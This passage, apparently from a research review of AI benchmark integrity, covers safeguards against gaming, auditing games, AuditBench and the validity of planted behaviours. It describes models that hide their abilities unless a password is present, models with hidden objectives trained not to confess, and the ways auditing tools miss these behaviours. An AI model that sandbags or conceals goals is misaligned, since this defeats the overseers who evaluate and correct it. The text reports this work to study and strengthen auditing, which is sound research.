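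In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong and colleagues show that renewal of this kind still leaves a tradeoff between scoring models precisely and hiding the evaluator's preferences. Suppose an evaluator grades models on one task, drawn at random from a private list. A developer who can't predict the task does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up, including some that aren't on the list. But one task gives a very noisy score. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-task grade has an error of about 20 points, while an average over 25 tasks has an error of about 4. However, using 25 tasks each round lets developers learn much sooner what kinds of task the evaluator prefers.

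Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit of 4B × m/(m + F) on the resulting harm, where m is the number of tasks revealed so far, F is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The harm can't exceed B anyway, so the formula is informative only while m is less than a third of F. With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed each month, that lasts 33 months. They conclude that evaluators must keep adding new kinds of task, because fresh questions of the old kinds won't restore the incentive to improve broadly. They support this with a proof and a simulation, so its practical importance is still uncertain.

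In alignment tests, new scenarios would prevent a model from repeating an answer it saw in training, but the model could still recognise a familiar style of test.

### Questions written to defeat a model

In Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people write questions that a current model gets wrong, then write new ones when a better model arrives. Akhtar and colleagues mention it as an example of a design that may resist saturation, but this is an observation about a few benchmarks, not a controlled comparison. The method is also expensive because people have to keep writing questions, and Wohnig and colleagues say that this limited its reach.

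The main objection is that a test built from questions one model gets wrong may be unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each answer half of all questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the writers keep only questions that B gets wrong, B scores 0% and A scores 50%, though they are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues raise this objection to Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models all failed.

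The unfairness is probably smaller in practice than in this example, because models tend to fail on the same questions. But some remains, and models related to the target may share some of its disadvantage. Collecting questions against several different models and leaving those models out of the ranking would reduce the problem.

Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, is a good way to find failures, but a collection of successful attacks can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

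### Checks on what a score measures

Partial-input baselines, such as classifiers that never see the premise, are among the most useful safeguards for the effort they take. They exposed the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI, and developers can routinely run a similar check before releasing any benchmark. For a lie detector, the equivalent check measures how well the system prompt alone predicts the label. These checks miss clues that depend on the whole input, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

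Contrast sets can catch those clues too. They pair each test item with a slightly altered copy that has a different correct answer, as Niven and Kao's reversed arguments do. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, a model that ignores the altered part scores 0%, instead of the 50% it gets when each item counts separately. Random guessing on yes/no items gets 25% of pairs right.

Altered copies take care to write and can be unnatural. The lie-detection test that put true and false answers under the same persona prompt had this drawback, but it still exposed probes that had mostly learned to recognise the prompt.

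Random baselines and repeated runs suit interpretability especially well. Chanin used both to identify unreliable SAE metrics. They mainly take computing time, and halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Confidence intervals require nothing extra and would prevent many false claims of progress. Blum and Hardt compared the public leader of the photo-quality competition with the next nine submissions on private data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two differed significantly from the leader.

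### Auditing games with planted behaviours

Interpretability and oversight researchers can create a test with a known answer by training a model to behave badly. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of humans. In an auditing game, one team trains the model and another tries to find out what is wrong with it without being told. In the best-known early game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective.

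*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, with a very different result, involving models that hide their abilities during a test. The red team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers that did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

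The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. The first result shows that the team had no reliable method, but not that it did worse than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would give one or fewer correct answers 19% of the time.

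Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some harmless models, which made it less reliable for detecting sandbagging than for removing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities for their own reasons.

The harmless models were an important part of this design. Without them, a team that suspects every model would look perfect.

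### AuditBench

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent that investigates 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. They instilled each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

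The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. In most conditions it also gets one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
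| Prefilling: the tool supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another model helped the agent by writing many varied prompts. Without that help, the agent did no better with the same three tools than with chat alone.

The text completion tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents (87% and 83% of runs in the two groups) than on models trained on conversations (about 31%, as implied by the overall average). Prompting a model to continue plain text is a good way to make it reproduce documents it learned from, so much of the tool's success may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

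Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, with an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. SAEs sometimes found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, on a model that cheats on programming tests, they identified features about programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

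Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it is a good reason to test tools in a whole investigation as well as alone. But AuditBench has no harmless models, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in an audit that must reach one conclusion.

Simple baselines matter here too. In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules, then compared ways of predicting those decisions. When the models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as every method that used their internals.

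### Whether planted cases predict natural ones

Planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. They averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to a model's activations made it write about the training topic even when the prompt was unrelated. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered a request for a joke with baking instructions. An agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model.

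This is a new form of annotation artifact, because the way researchers made the example reveals the answer. In that study, mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found mixing much less dependable. In eight comparisons with one type of tool, mixing made the behaviour harder to find twice and easier twice, and made little difference four times.

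Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools found the quirk still varied greatly between methods, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The most realistic method, which built the quirk into the model's original training, usually produced some of the quirks that were hardest to find.

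They also trained new models to imitate the ones with planted quirks. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The imitators learn from the ordinary answers of the models they imitate and may not pick up traces of the original training data.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that conversation scores for 80 of the Pando models had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Some answered only "yes" or "no" when asked to explain a decision. In another set of 19 planted models, a tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 0.9). Wang and colleagues recommend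 checking that a planted model shows the behaviour only when it should, is still generally capable, and resembles the original in its reasoning and activations.

Even the first of these checks can fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set its criteria before testing 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant cases and clearly more often than an ordinary model, and only seven passed. The comparison model was Qwen 3, while AuditBench's main findings use Llama, so the result doesn't directly undermine them. But if a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing may not be at fault.

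Another option is to test tools on behaviour that a model already has. Researchers can add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, see whether the model's answer changes, and then check whether a tool detects the hint's influence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses such tasks to test a tool that describes activations in words. The known answer comes from a controlled change to the question, so researchers don't have to plant a behaviour in the model. But these tasks don't always carry over to other models, because some require a fact that the model can't report when asked, and more capable models often can.

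None of these studies compares a tool's success on planted behaviours with its success on natural ones. They do show that which tool does best can depend on how a behaviour was planted, so results on one set of planted models can't be a reliable guide to all the others, let alone to natural cases. A tool that fails on easy planted cases is unlikely to be ready for use, but success on them is only a small part of the evidence needed to show that a tool is ready.

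### Secret questions and public designs

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules secret but making its design public. The design is an account of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does so.

One proposed model for AI benchmarks is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence that their scores predict anything outside the test.

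AI companies can log the questions that testers send to their servers. NIST, the US standards agency, avoids this problem in its face-recognition tests by running companies' software itself on images the companies never see. It often keeps the images secret afterwards, and it publishes the results. An independent custodian also has less reason to favour a particular company. To have their most capable AI models tested this way, developers would have to give the custodian secure access to the models themselves, which is a much larger concession than answering questions.

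These are case studies, so they show that the arrangement is possible but not how much it reduces gaming. Secrecy also stops outsiders from correcting faulty questions, because they can't see them. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro by examining its public tasks. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that test makers publish a digital fingerprint of each question in advance and reveal a random selection later, so that others can check for errors and tampering. They have built a prototype called PeerBench, but have not yet shown that it works at scale. Secrecy did not measurably slow saturation in the study of 60 benchmarks, though only four were private.

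An interpretability benchmark has to hide which behaviour was planted in a model, because researchers need full access to the model's activations. AuditBench released its models and training data, which helps others build tools but also lets them tune those tools to the 14 known behaviours. A custodian could keep a second collection of models private for occasional blind tests, including some with planted behaviours and some that are harmless.

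### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Otherwise the decision may fall to a company with an interest in the ranking, as when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. A useful rule has to specify the statistical test as well as the threshold, because LiveCodeBench counted as saturated under one version of the saturation index but not under another.

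Once every leading model passes a safety test, it can't rank them, but it can still catch a later model that fails. Developers should probably then stop advertising the score but keep running the test. If they have trained on its scenarios, a pass no longer means much, and they need new ones.

There is no good evidence yet that retirement rules change how people use benchmarks. The table rates a safeguard as "shown to work" if a proof or direct evidence shows that it serves its stated purpose, "plausible" if the evidence is indirect, and "unsupported" if there is little evidence or the evidence is against it.

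| Safeguard and purpose | Rating | Main cost or limit | Use in interpretability and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission caps, to limit adaptive overfitting | Plausible | Extra accounts evade them | Easy to adopt, but few teams compete so far |
| A second hidden test set for final results | Shown to work | Leaves less data for public scores | Good for release decisions if developers see the results once |
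| The Ladder and the reusable holdout, to limit adaptive overfitting | Shown to work | The practical need is small | Little help with very small test sets |
| New test sets, to measure adaptive overfitting | Shown to work | Hard to match the old data | Useful, but new scenarios may still look like tests |
| Regular renewal, to limit contamination | Plausible | Constant work, and scores are harder to compare | Needs new kinds of scenario as well as new items |
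| Questions written against a model, to delay saturation | Plausible | Unfair to the target model | Good for finding failures, not for estimating rates |
| Partial-input baselines and contrast sets, to expose shortcuts | Shown to work | Contrast sets take careful writing | Already exposed faulty lie detectors |
| Random baselines, repeated runs and confidence intervals | Shown to work | Computing time | Already exposed unreliable SAE metrics |
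| Planted behaviours, to expose weak tools | Shown to work | Results depend on the training method | Need harmless models and several training methods |
| Planted behaviours, to predict success on natural ones | Unsupported | No direct comparison exists | The largest gap in testing auditing tools |
| Secret questions with a public design and an independent custodian | Plausible | Outsiders can't find errors in the questions | Requires secure access to developers' models |
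| Secret questions, to prevent saturation | Unsupported | Less outside scrutiny | No reason to expect a better result |
| Retirement rules set in advance | Plausible | Depend on the chosen statistical test | Retire the ranking but keep the test |
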